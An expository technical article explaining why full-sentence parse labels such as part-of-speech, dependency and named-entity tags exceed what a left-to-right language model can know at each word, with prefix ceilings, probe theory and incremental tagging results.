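# Full-sentence parse labels and what a left-to-right language model can know at each word

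## Parser labels and language models that read left to right

To find out what a language model represents about grammar, researchers often compare its internal activations with linguistic labels such as parts of speech, grammatical relations, phrases and names. A human annotator or a parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence) assigns these labels with the whole sentence in view. Most large language models, by contrast, compute their activations at a word from only that word and the words before it. In a sentence that begins "I watched her duck", the label for "duck" can depend on what comes next. If the sentence continues with "quack", "duck" is a noun, meaning the bird. If it continues with "under the table", "duck" is most naturally a verb, meaning to bend down, although the noun reading is still possible. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) use this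 example to introduce the problem in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*. Although the tag of "duck" differs between the two sentences, a left-to-right model has the same activations at "duck" in both, because its input up to that point is the same four words.

### The labels

A part-of-speech tag gives the category of a word, such as noun, verb or determiner. Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme for many languages, has 17 of these tags. Other tag sets make finer distinctions, such as between singular and plural nouns.

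A dependency arc links two words, a head and the dependent that attaches to it. In "the dog bit the vet", "dog" and "vet" attach to "bit" as its subject and object, and each "the" attaches to the noun after it. Every word has one head, except the main verb, which attaches to an artificial root, so the arcs form a tree. Phrase structure instead groups neighbouring words into nested units. In the same sentence, the noun phrase "the vet" is inside the verb phrase "bit the vet".

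Named-entity tags mark the names of people, places, organisations and the like. The usual notation is IOB, which puts one tag on every word: B on the first word of a name, I on each later word of the name, and O on any word outside a name. "Ada Lovelace lived in London" is tagged B-PER, I-PER, O, O, B-LOC.

The programs that assign such labels freely use later parts of the sentence. The tagger that Toutanova, Klein and colleagues describe in *Feature-Rich Part-of-Speech Tagging with a Cyclic Dependency Network* conditions each word's tag on the tags to its left and right. For "duck", these include the tag of "quack" or "under".

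### What a causal model computes at each word

A language model first cuts its text into tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a vector of activations for every position, the hidden state. In a transformer, the standard architecture, positions exchange information through attention, which mixes into the state at one position a weighted sum of information from others. A causal (or autoregressive) language model learns to predict each next token, and a causal mask keeps the answer out of its input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the operation as

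$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The product of Q and K holds a score for every pair of positions, and dividing by the square root of d_k, the dimension of the key vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1, and V holds the vectors that the weights combine. The mask M adds 0 where position j is at or before position i, and minus infinity where j comes later. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get no weight.

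Adding layers does not give a position access to later words. The state at position t in one layer depends on states at positions 1 to t in the layer below, and none of those depends on anything past t. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the receptive field of position i as the set of tokens from the first to the i-th. Text-generation software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them at every step, which works only because they never change. For example, the keys and values stored for "duck" stay the same when "quack" arrives. Some interpretability tools build in the same rule. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system in which language models write descriptions of single neurons, includes a prompt that forbids descriptions that depend on words after the one where the neuron activates.

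A bidirectional encoder such as BERT has no such mask. Every token can attend to every other, so the state at "duck" can differ between the two sentences from the first attention layer onward. Early studies of grammar in transformers mostly used such encoders, but *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, describes causal attention as the dominant design for large language models. An experimenter can give a causal model some of the same benefit by removing the mask or feeding it the sentence twice, but the model's states are then no longer those of ordinary generation.

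### Probes

Researchers usually make the comparison with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from hidden states. If the probe predicts the tags of new words well, the hidden states contain information about tags. A probe cannot show on its own whether the model uses that information.

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) uses states from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, a causal model, recorded as it processed the sentences of an English treebank of about 252,000 words. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, re-expressed each state as a few active features out of some 131,000. These features were the input to 17 probes, one for each Universal Dependencies tag. The probes scored well for most tags. They did best on punctuation and closed classes such as determiners, and among the open classes they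 did best on nouns and verbs. Full-sentence tags probably work this well because the word itself and its left context leave little doubt about the tag for most English words.

The direction of reading is easy to overlook when choosing which token represents a word. Where a word spans several tokens, Bondielli and colleagues use the first, on the ground that the word's identity becomes available there. In a causal model, that is true only of single-token words. At the first token of a longer word, the model has not yet read the rest of the word, so its state covers even less than the prefix, meaning the words of the sentence up to and including the current one.

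### Hypothesis functions

*DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) presents a general software system for this kind of comparison. It scores how closely the units of a network (single coordinates of its hidden state) follow a pattern the user chooses. The user writes the pattern as a hypothesis function, which takes a text and returns one number for each symbol (character or word). For a network that completes database queries character by character, a function for the keyword SELECT returns 1 on its six letters and 0 elsewhere. A function can also return values other than 0 and 1, such as the running count of characters, to test whether the network counts them.

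A network unit's activations at each symbol form a second list of the same length, and an affinity measure compares the two lists. For a single unit, the measure can be correlation or mutual information. For a group of units, it can be the score of a logistic regression, also called a probe, that predicts the hypothesis values from all the units together.

DeepBase can convert a parse tree into lists of numbers in two ways. Each node becomes a function that is 1 throughout the node's span, or 1 only at the span's two ends, and 0 elsewhere. In the string ((1+2)), the outer pair of brackets gives 1111111 as a span and 1000001 as end signals, and the inner pair gives 0111110 and 0100010. Adding the two spans gives 1222221, the depth of nesting at each character. Sellam and colleagues note that the same coding would also work for other structures, such as entities and the relations between them.

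The only formal requirement on a hypothesis function is that its output have the right length. It may consult the entire text before it puts a value on the first symbol, and any function that starts from a finished parse does so. Applied to the opening example, with phrases as a standard phrase-structure analysis would draw them, two such functions give these values:

| Function and continuation | I | watched | her | duck |
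|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, before "quack" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noun, before "under the table" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside a noun phrase, before "quack" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Inside a noun phrase, before "under the table" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No unit of a causal model can match both versions of either function, since its four activations are the same in both sentences.

*DeepBase* also proposes a source of labels that avoids much of this problem, though Sellam and colleagues present it only as another source of hypotheses. A shift-reduce parser works through a text in a loop, at each step either reading the next symbol or combining items it already holds into a larger unit. The value of any variable in that loop, such as the size of the stack or whether a particular grammar rule has just applied, can label the symbol just read. The label depends only on text already read and, if the parser looks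 ahead before acting, on the next symbol. Researchers later based probes for causal models on parser actions of this kind.

The system's check on high-scoring units also fits labels of this kind better. It changes only the last symbol of a prefix and tests whether activations change more when the hypothesis value changes than when it stays the same. In "He watched Rick and Morty", swapping "and" for "or" should change a conjunction detector's activation less than swapping it for "chicken". In the formal definition, the hypothesis function runs on a string that ends at the changed symbol, so it must have a value there without using later words.

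Sellam and colleagues ran the system on two recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state forward from symbol to symbol. One of them completed queries by predicting the next character from the ones before it. Its 190 hypothesis functions came from parse trees, with two for each category of the grammar, one coded as a span and the other as end signals. The experiment therefore paired parser labels with a left-to-right network, but its main purpose was to measure running time.

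The other was an English-to-German translation model from the OpenNMT toolkit, with tags from the Stanford CoreNLP tagger. On about 6,000 sentences with 46 tags, DeepBase's precision scores for individual tags correlated at 0.84 with those from the scripts of an earlier study by Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues. A trained encoder predicted tags and phrase types far better than an untrained one, which did well only on simple items such as full stops. In the trained encoder's upper layer, 372 units contributed to detecting verbs and only 9 to detecting punctuation such as the full stop.

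How relevant those results are to left-to-right models depends on the encoder's direction, which *DeepBase* doesn't give. It describes the encoder only as two layers of 500 units. OpenNMT's *Models* page, which documents the toolkit's older Lua version, lists a plain recurrent encoder as the default and a bidirectional one as an option. Sellam and colleagues used the PyTorch version, so the Lua default doesn't establish which encoder they used. With a plain encoder, the state at "duck" would be computed without "quack", as in any causal model.

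### The mismatch

Let a sentence consist of the words w₁ to wₙ. The full-sentence label of word t, written yₜ, and the hidden state at that word, hₜ, are then functions of different inputs:

$$y_t = f_t(w_1, \ldots, w_n) \qquad\qquad h_t = g(w_1, \ldots, w_t)$$

A probe's only input is hₜ, so its output also depends only on w₁ to wₜ, however large the probe and however good the model. If two sentences share their first t words but differ in the label of word t, the probe gives the same output for both and is wrong about at least one. The best accuracy any predictor can reach from the prefix alone is the prefix ceiling. It depends on the prefix posterior, which is the probability of each label given the prefix. The language and the labels determine this posterior, so the ceiling would be the same for a perfect model.

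With a bidirectional encoder, the parse label and the model's state at each word both depend on the whole sentence, so the problem disappears. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models that appeared up to July 2025. Of these, 59% studied only bidirectional models, 28% only causal models and 13% both. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. Probing was almost absent from the studies of causal models. Graichen and colleagues suspect this is an accident of timing, since causal models became dominant when probing was already in decline, and they add that many studies of internal mechanisms include a probe as one step. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. That figure comes largely from bidirectional models, for which full-sentence labels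 are a fair target, so it is weak evidence about what a causal model's state contains at each word.

For a causal model, some labels are still undetermined at the word that carries them, such as whether "duck" is a noun or a verb. If a probe gets the tag wrong at that word, the error does not show that the model lacks the category, because the probe would be wrong just as often on a state that assigned noun and verb their correct probabilities.

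Arcs can lead to words that the model has not read yet. In "the dog bit the vet", three of the five words have their head to the right: both instances of "the", and "dog". At the first "the", the model has no state for "dog" to use in a comparison. The state at "the" can hold at most an expectation that some noun will follow. Labels whose value can refer to a word further right are called forward-looking labels. The end of an unfinished phrase raises the same difficulty as a head the model has not read.

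Training shapes the state at each word to predict the next token. The state at "duck" might therefore hold the category of "duck", a forecast of the next word's category, or both. If the prediction doesn't need the category of "duck", it is unclear why the state would hold it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces how such features arise. The error on the next token trains the state directly. Errors on later tokens also train it, because later positions attend back to it, which the paper calls pre-caching. And because the model applies the same parameters at every position, a feature that helps prediction at one position also appears at others, which the paper calls circuit sharing.

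Rofin and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the first half of each sequence is random and the second half repeats the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. During the random half, knowing that the previous token was "A" doesn't help predict the next one. Small transformers with ordinary training still represented this information there. The representation in the random half was most fragile when the researchers blocked both indirect routes, and models without pre-caching never learned the task.

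## How much a prefix can tell about a label

The noun and verb readings of "duck" after "I watched her" need not be equally likely. Their probabilities depend on how English sentences with this beginning usually continue, so we can work out the limit on a causal model's accuracy at "duck" from text alone.

### Posterior, ceiling and entropy

Suppose someone draws sentences at random from a large body of text and stops each one at word t. The prefix posterior is the probability of each possible full-sentence label k of that word, given the words so far:

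$$p_k(w_1,\ldots,w_t) = \Pr(y_t = k \mid w_1,\ldots,w_t)$$

For "duck", the posterior of the noun label is the share of sentences beginning "I watched her duck" in which the full parse labels the word a noun. This share can differ between kinds of text, since the noun is presumably more common in a farming magazine than in reports of boxing matches.

Someone who has to guess the label does best to pick the one with the highest posterior, and that guess is right with exactly that probability. The average over all prefixes is the prefix ceiling:

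$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \, p_k(w_1,\ldots,w_t)\right]$$

Statisticians usually work with the lowest possible error rate, 1 − C, which they call the Bayes error. For two labels with probabilities p and 1 − p, the Bayes error is the smaller probability averaged over prefixes.

The ceiling depends only on the top guess. The conditional entropy of the label given the prefix takes in the whole posterior and measures the remaining uncertainty in bits:

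$$H(y_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k\right]$$

It is 0 if every prefix determines its label and 1 if every prefix leaves two labels equally likely. The information that later words add is the difference between this entropy and the entropy that remains after the whole sentence:

$$I(y_t;\, w_{t+1},\ldots,w_n \mid w_1,\ldots,w_t) = H(y_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_t) - H(y_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_n)$$

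If a deterministic parser assigns the labels, the last term is zero, because the finished sentence fixes the label. Later words then supply all the information about the label that the prefix lacks. The last term can be above zero when human annotators disagree or when the sentence itself is ambiguous. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) computes a term of this kind exactly for artificial grammars by adding up the probabilities of all the trees a sentence could have. The resulting entropy is a lower bound on the cross-entropy of any classifier, even one that takes the whole sentence as input.

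### Why no probe can pass the ceiling

A causal language model's hidden state depends only on the prefix, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes in its problem setup. The ceiling on how well a label can be predicted from the prefix therefore also applies to a probe on that state.

The general principle is the data-processing inequality, which holds that processing a signal cannot add information about anything else. Once the prefix is known, the state carries no further information about the label, and so

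$$I(y_t;\, h_t) \le I(y_t;\, w_1,\ldots,w_t)$$

This inequality limits information in bits, which does not by itself limit accuracy. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove a version that holds for any way of scoring predictions. Applied here, their proof starts with the best rule for predicting the label from the state. Someone who has only the prefix can run the model to obtain the state and then apply the same rule, so the best prediction from the prefix scores at least as well as the best prediction from the state. If the model has a random element, such as dropout, this person can draw the random numbers too. When each wrong guess is scored as 1 and each right guess as 0, the result is a limit on accuracy: no rule that uses the state can be more accurate than the best rule that uses the prefix.

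Their result also implies that additional input never makes the best prediction worse. If a probe can wait for some number of further words, called the delay, before it labels the current one, the ceiling never falls as the delay grows. With enough delay, it reaches the value for the full sentence.

The state in a standard causal transformer almost never falls short of the ceiling by losing part of the prefix. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the initial weights are random and training consists of a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, then with probability one any two different prompts produce different states at their last token. The result also covers every word inside a longer sentence, because the causal mask makes the state at that word the same as the last state of a prompt that stops there.

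In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the states of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (locally equal to a power series), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing in it. To rule out the first case, they construct one setting of the weights at which the distance isn't zero. They then show that gradient descent does not move the weights onto the thin set. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same state. Exceptions are possible if, for example, someone gives two vocabulary items identical embeddings or rounds the numbers coarsely.

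An unlimited probe could therefore reconstruct the prefix from the state and compute the posterior from it, so the best accuracy from the state equals the prefix ceiling. This is also true of an untrained transformer, because the theorem holds at random initialisation. A trained model doesn't contain more information about the tag of "duck" than an untrained one, but training can change how easily a probe of limited size, with limited data, extracts that information.

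### Probing as a measurement of information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had drawn a similar conclusion about BERT. They define what a state R contains about a label T as the mutual information of the two:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Nobody knows the true probabilities behind the last term, but a probe q that outputs probabilities gives an upper bound on it. The probe's cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q for the correct label, splits into two parts:

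$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid R)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid R)\big)\right]$$

The KL term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy therefore gives the best estimate, and Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, even if it is complex. Other researchers had preferred simple probes because they worried that a complex one might learn the task by itself instead of finding structure in the states. On the information-theoretic view, learning the task and finding structure are the same thing.

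They also prove that BERT's states for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its labels as the sentence does. They conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but not about the representations.

They assume that every state is unique to one sentence and one position, so a perfect probe could recover the whole sentence from the state of any single word. This assumption needs changing for a causal model, because the two sentences that begin "I watched her duck" have the same state at "duck". That state is unique only to the prefix, so a perfect probe would measure the prefix entropy.

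Their measurements give a rough idea of how much later words can matter for tags. In an English treebank, a word's tag had an entropy of 3.61 bits before the probe received any input. A probe given only a fixed vector for the word reduced this to 0.39 bits. A probe given the states of multilingual BERT, which draw on context from both sides of the word, reduced it to 0.23. A prefix includes the word itself, so the tag's entropy given the prefix can't be higher than its entropy given the word alone. Later words can therefore add at most about 0.39 bits of information about a word's tag on average. The 0.16-bit gap between the two probes reflects context on both sides, which suggests that the true figure is smaller still.

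Grammatical relations depend more on context. Pimentel and colleagues gave the probe a word and its head and had it predict the type of arc between them. The figures were 1.00 bits without context and 0.45 bits with it.

### A small average can hide large local gaps

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that after some prefix the current word is a noun with probability 0.7 and a verb with probability 0.3. The ceiling at that word is 0.70. The entropy is

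$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

which is close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. Now suppose that 5% of the words in a corpus are like this and that the prefix determines the tag of all the others. The ceiling for the corpus is

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.985$$

and the average entropy is only 0.044 bits. A probe that scores 98% looks almost perfect, and few readers would ask about the rest. Yet on the 5% of words where the later context matters, the best possible probe is wrong almost a third of the time. Its errors all fall on one side. It answers "noun" at every one of these words, so it gets all the nouns right and all the verbs wrong, although a state with the exact posterior would assign the verb a probability of 0.3 each time.

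The ceiling in the example lowers a causal model's accuracy by 0.015, and a comparison of published scores would probably miss a gap that small. Graichen and colleagues ran a regression on 1,577 accuracy scores from probing studies and found no significant difference between causal and bidirectional models. The coefficient for causal models was 0.018, with a standard error of 0.03, twice the gap in the example. The regression also pools studies that differ in their tasks and models, so it can't show whether later words matter at particular positions.

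### The case for full-sentence labels

A researcher could accept all of this and still train probes on full-sentence labels, for a good reason. Take 1,000 sentences that begin with the prefix from the example. The probe receives the same state 1,000 times, about 700 times with the label "noun" and about 300 times with "verb". If it gives the noun a probability of q, its average cross-entropy is

$$-0.7\log_2 q - 0.3\log_2(1-q)$$

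This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.88 bits. A probe that gave the noun a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 2.00 bits, because it would give the label of the 300 verbs a probability of only 0.01. Training therefore moves the probe toward the posterior, even though no label in the data is itself a probability. Each full-sentence label is in effect a random draw from the prefix posterior, and with enough draws a sufficiently flexible probe converges to the posterior given the state.

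On this view, full-sentence labels are sound training targets, but it is a mistake to read the remaining 1.5% of errors or 0.88 bits as syntax that the model lacks. The right comparison is with the ceiling instead of 100%. I think this defence is correct under certain conditions, but many studies don't meet them.

The first condition is that the probe is flexible enough to fit the true probabilities. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) confirm that the true probabilities minimise cross-entropy over all possible predictors, but show that the best predictor in a restricted family can give wrong probabilities. Their counterexample uses logistic regression, the usual linear probe, with a single number as input. One class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of either class is therefore 0.5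 between −1 and 1, and jumps to 0 or 1 on either side. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its probabilities are wrong over much of the range. Ambiguous words could produce the same pattern, with a band of states at an intermediate probability between two groups of clear cases.

Small samples can also distort a probe's estimates, because most prefixes of more than a few words occur only once in a corpus and each has its own state. A flexible probe can memorise the one label it has for each state and become far too confident. A simple probe avoids this but may be unable to express the posterior. Limited data affected some of Pimentel and colleagues' results. For Turkish tags, the probe on BERT's states had a cross-entropy of 0.36 bits and the probe on context-free word vectors 0.23, although in theory BERT's states can't contain less information than the word alone.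 Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, therefore measure what a learner can extract from a given amount of data. Processing can increase this amount by making information easier to find, but under a weak assumption about the learner's prior, it still can't exceed the true mutual information. A causal model can thus make a tag easier to learn, but it can't raise the limit set by the prefix.

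Lack of data also distorts estimates of the ceiling itself. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that estimates of the Bayes error from a few labels per item are too low on average, which makes the estimated ceiling too high. With one continuation per prefix, the observed label always has a share of 100%, so the estimated ceiling is 1 whatever the true ceiling is. With two continuations, the estimate for the example above averages 0.79 instead of 0.70. Using a probe's probabilities can still give a wrong estimate, even if they are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 40% happen 40% of the time. A predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency of nouns is calibrated too, but it gives every prefix the same probability. Better estimates need other sources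 of continuations or probabilities.

Correlation scores, which tools such as DeepBase use for single units, involve no training that could recover the posterior. They have a ceiling of their own. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) shows that the highest correlation any function of X can have with Y is the correlation ratio η. For a hypothesis function with values 0 and 1, X is the prefix and

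$$\eta^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\Pr(y_t = 1 \mid w_1,\ldots,w_t)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y_t)}$$

The difference between the label and its prefix posterior averages to zero at every prefix, so it has zero covariance with any causal unit. A unit's correlation with the full-sentence label is therefore its correlation with the prefix posterior multiplied by η. This shrinks every unit's correlation by the same factor, so the ranking of units for a given label stays the same, apart from sampling noise.

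Correlations cannot be compared across labels, because η differs from label to label. Suppose that a fifth of the unambiguous words in the invented corpus are nouns. The highest possible correlation for the noun function is then 0.97. Consider also a category that occurs only at the ambiguous words, with probability 0.3 at each. Its accuracy ceiling is still 0.985, which a probe reaches by always answering "no", but its highest possible correlation is 0.54. Someone comparing the two correlations could conclude that the model represents the second category poorly, even if one unit matched that category's posterior exactly.

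The defence also does not justify judging a feature on single ambiguous words. For instance, a researcher reading examples of a "noun feature" may count its activation on "duck" as a false positive because the word is a verb in the full parse, even though the activation may exactly match the probability, given the prefix, that the word is a noun.

### The suffix-swap check

To test whether a word's label depends on later text, one can keep the sentence up to that word and look for a different continuation that makes the parser change the label. When a causal language model runs on both versions, its states at the word are identical in every layer, apart from tiny rounding differences that can arise when software processes inputs of different lengths. A larger difference suggests an error in the set-up. For example, the tokenizer may have merged the end of the prefix with the start of the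 new text, or the code may have removed the causal mask.

*Learned Incremental Representations for Parsing* (Kitaev, Lu and Klein, 2022) describes a system in which GPT-2, a causal model, assigns each word one of a small set of symbols, and a second network builds a phrase-structure tree from the symbols alone. In the paper's example, "Lucas brought the groceries for him" and "Lucas brought the groceries for himself" receive the same symbols on the first five words and different ones on the last. In the first tree, "for him" belongs to the noun phrase with "the groceries", while in the second, "for himself" attaches to the verb phrase. A hypothesis function for "inside a noun phrase" would therefore be 1 at "for" in the first sentence and 0 in the second, even though GPT-2's state at "for" is the same in both.

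On a test set made of such pairs, a probe's accuracy cannot exceed 50%. This limit is lower than the 70% in the earlier example because each label appears equally often in the pairs, whatever its frequency in ordinary text. A bidirectional encoder could score 100% on the same pairs, but only because it has access to the later words, so the higher score would not show that it represents grammar better.

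One successful swap proves that the prefix doesn't determine the label, but it doesn't show that the ambiguity matters much in practice, because the second continuation might be very rare. Failing to find a swap is weaker evidence, since a continuation that nobody tried might change the label.

### A grammar in which the last word decides

Li and Risteski (2021) prove a formal version of the same idea in *The Limitations of Limited Context for Constituency Parsing*. They start from sentences such as "I drink coffee with milk" and "I drink coffee with friends", where the last word changes the structure of the earlier words, and construct an artificial grammar in which this effect is extreme.

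The grammar has m sentences, all equally likely. Every sentence begins with the same words a₁ to aₘ₊₁, continues with the same L filler words and ends with one of m different words, c₁ to cₘ. The first m + 1 words form a phrase with two parts, and the last word determines where the division falls. With m = 3 and one filler word, the sentences have these structures:

| Sentence | Division of the first four words |
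|---|---|
| a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄ a₅ c₁ | a₁ / a₂ a₃ a₄ |
| a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄ a₅ c₂ | a₁ a₂ / a₃ a₄ |
| a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄ a₅ c₃ | a₁ a₂ a₃ / a₄ |

The theorem concerns parsers that assign a number, called a syntactic distance, to each gap between neighbouring words. A fixed procedure then builds a tree by cutting the sentence at the gap with the largest number, cutting each piece the same way, and so on. To parse the sentence with cₖ correctly, the parser must give the gap between aₖ and aₖ₊₁ the largest number of any gap within the first m + 1 words.

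Suppose the parser computes each number from the words up to that gap's right-hand word and at most L words after it. The filler words place the last word beyond this range for every gap that matters. The parser therefore assigns the same numbers to the first m + 1 words of all m sentences, and so divides those words the same way. It is right on at most one of the sentences, with probability at most 1/m, which approaches zero as m grows.

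The posterior over the m divisions is uniform until the last word, so before then the ceiling on accuracy is 1/m and the entropy is log₂ m bits. The last word removes all of that uncertainty. With m = 100, a left-to-right parser that chooses a division before the last word is right 1% of the time. A probe that predicts at each of the words a₂ to a₁₀₁ whether the second part begins there could predict "no" every time and score 99% averaged over words without ever finding the division.

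Li and Risteski prove the same limit for transition-based parsers, which build a tree by a sequence of actions as they read. Either kind of parser can represent the most likely tree of any sentence from such a grammar if it has the whole sentence available at every step. Parsers that read from right to left face the same limit on a mirror-image grammar. Li and Risteski caution that difficulty with one constructed grammar need not carry over to real text, and that their results concern what a parser can represent, not what it learns in training.

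The theorem applies to systems that commit to part of the structure at each word. The parsers with delay zero in *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing* (2023) do this, since they predict each word's label directly from the state at that word. A probe that reads full-sentence labels from a causal model word by word also does this.

This limit on probes does not apply once the model has read the deciding word. When a causal model reaches cₖ, it has read the entire sentence, and the result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that its states at that word almost certainly differ between the m sentences. A probe at the last word can therefore recover the division exactly, even though no probe at the earlier words could.

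Results from Kitaev and colleagues suggest that this distinction matters for real English too. They tested parsers on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank and measured F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. A parser that used GPT-2's states to attach each word as it arrived scored 87.66. Their own system scored 94.97. It also fixes one symbol per word from left to right, but the second network builds the tree. That network reads the symbols in both directions, so a later symbol can determine where an earlier word attaches. In Li and Risteski's grammar, the last word's symbol alone would have to identify the division, which this system's 256 symbols would allow for m up to 256.

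## Word tags and named entities that later words decide

In Li and Risteski's grammar, the deciding word can be any distance away. In English, the word that resolves an ambiguous tag is usually close and often the next one, although some tags remain ambiguous for several words. Which words are ambiguous also depends on the tag set.

### Words with more than one possible tag

The table compares the Penn Treebank tag set, which has about 45 tags, with the smaller Universal Dependencies set on six English words. Each word appears with two continuations that give it different uses.

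| Word | Continuations | Penn Treebank | Universal Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| duck | I watched her duck quack / under the table | noun / verb | noun / verb |
| her | I watched her brother / from the window | possessive / personal pronoun | pronoun in both |
| that | I know that boy / he left | determiner / preposition or conjunction | determiner / subordinating conjunction |
| assigned | The dancer assigned the ballet to a colleague / achieved incredible success | past tense / participle | verb in both |
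| to | She went to school / teach | one tag for every "to" | adposition / particle |
| in | She turned in her essay / chair | particle / preposition | adposition in both |

The prefix ceiling therefore depends on the tag set, even for the same model and text. Universal Dependencies tags, which Bondielli and colleagues used, avoid the ambiguity of "her", "assigned" and "in" but make "to" ambiguous.

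The next word is usually enough to decide the tag of "her", "that" or "to", but the tag stays open longer if the next word is itself ambiguous. After "I watched her duck", the tags of "her" and "duck" are both open, since "her" is a possessive if "duck" is a noun and an object if "duck" is a verb. In "I know that sheep", "that" is a determiner if the sentence ends there and a conjunction if it continues with "eat grass". "That" can also stand alone as a pronoun, as in "I know that." Universal Dependencies tags this use separately from the determiner, but the Penn tag set uses the determiner tag for both. "She went to work" can continue with "by train" or "the night shift", so deciding the tag of "to" may also take two more words.

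Verb forms in "-ed" can stay ambiguous the longest. The sentence about the dancer who achieved success comes from *When Only Time Will Tell* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2024), which studies sentences that lead readers to a wrong first analysis. "Assigned" looks like the main verb, and "the ballet" fits that reading. Only "achieved", three words after "assigned", makes it clear that someone assigned the ballet to the dancer. A longer description of the ballet would delay "achieved" further. Earlier words often prevent the ambiguity, as in "had assigned", and verbs whose past tense and past participle differ, such as "gave" and "given", never have it.

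Some sentences mislead readers without containing an ambiguous tag. Another of their examples is "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention". A reader may first take "the grant" as the object of "noticed" and then find that it is the subject of "gained", but "grant" is a noun either way.

In the table, the word that decides the tag for "in" is two words away. Sometimes the tag is uncertain even given the whole sentence. Toutanova and colleagues found that two versions of the Penn annotations differ in hundreds of adverb, particle and preposition tags.

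### What taggers gain from later words

The same researchers trained their tagger on newspaper text with different neighbouring tags as input. With only the word itself, including its spelling, it got 93.69% of tags right. Adding the previous word's tag raised this to 95.79%, adding the next word's tag instead raised it to 95.14%, and adding both raised it to 96.57%. The tags of the two previous words gave 96.05%, so adding the next word's tag to the previous word's tag helped more than adding a second tag from the left.

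None of these figures measures accuracy from the prefix alone. Even the left-to-right version picked the best tag sequence for the whole sentence, so later words could still influence earlier tags. But a later word can fail to correct an earlier tag, as in the paper's example "will to fight". Nouns often come before "to" and modal verbs rarely do, so "to" is evidence that "will" is a noun. The left-to-right model can't use this evidence because it only scores how probable each tag is after the previous one. Since "to" has a single Penn tag, the probability of that tag is about 1 whatever comes before it, and "will" gets its more common tag, modal verb.

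Beuck, Köhn and Menzel (2011), in *Decision Strategies for Incremental POS Tagging*, measured the prefix case directly. They made three taggers label each word before reading the next one, and then allowed a delay of one or two words. These are the accuracies of one of them, a statistical tagger called TnT:

| Further words read | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30% | 94.93% |
| 1 | 96.10% | 96.97% |
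| 2 | 96.19% | 97.08% |
| Whole sentence | 96.26% | 97.14% |

In English, seeing one more word recovers more than four fifths of the loss. But the taggers' features cover at most two words on either side, so the experiment could hardly have found a benefit from more distant words. The best possible predictor may also gain a different amount from later words than these taggers do.

Beuck and colleagues also let the taggers give two answers per word without delay. The correct tag was among the two for 98.6% to 98.7% of English words, a higher rate than the same taggers achieved with one answer and the whole sentence. The prefix usually narrows the choice to two tags, even where it doesn't determine which is correct.

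Their breakdown of TnT's extra errors in English shows which words need the later context. The largest group, 19.3%, is relative words given the preposition-or-conjunction tag. "That" is the main English word with both uses, as in "the claim that surprised us" and "the claim that he lied". Adjectives tagged as nouns account for 12.8% ("the cold" could be a complete phrase until "water" follows), and participles tagged as past tense for 10.0%. Confusions between nouns and verbs are not among the ten largest groups, so "duck" illustrates the problem clearly but probably causes few errors in newspaper text. Confusions between common and proper nouns are also missing from the ten; taggers make them often, but later words do little to prevent them.

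*Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2020) makes a similar comparison with neural networks. On Penn-style tags, a left-to-right recurrent network scored 94.98%, a bidirectional one 96.44% and BERT 97.87%. On named entities, their F1 scores were 70.78, 88.79 and 93.52. BERT was pretrained on a large amount of text, so the two recurrent networks are the fairer comparison, although the bidirectional one has more parameters.

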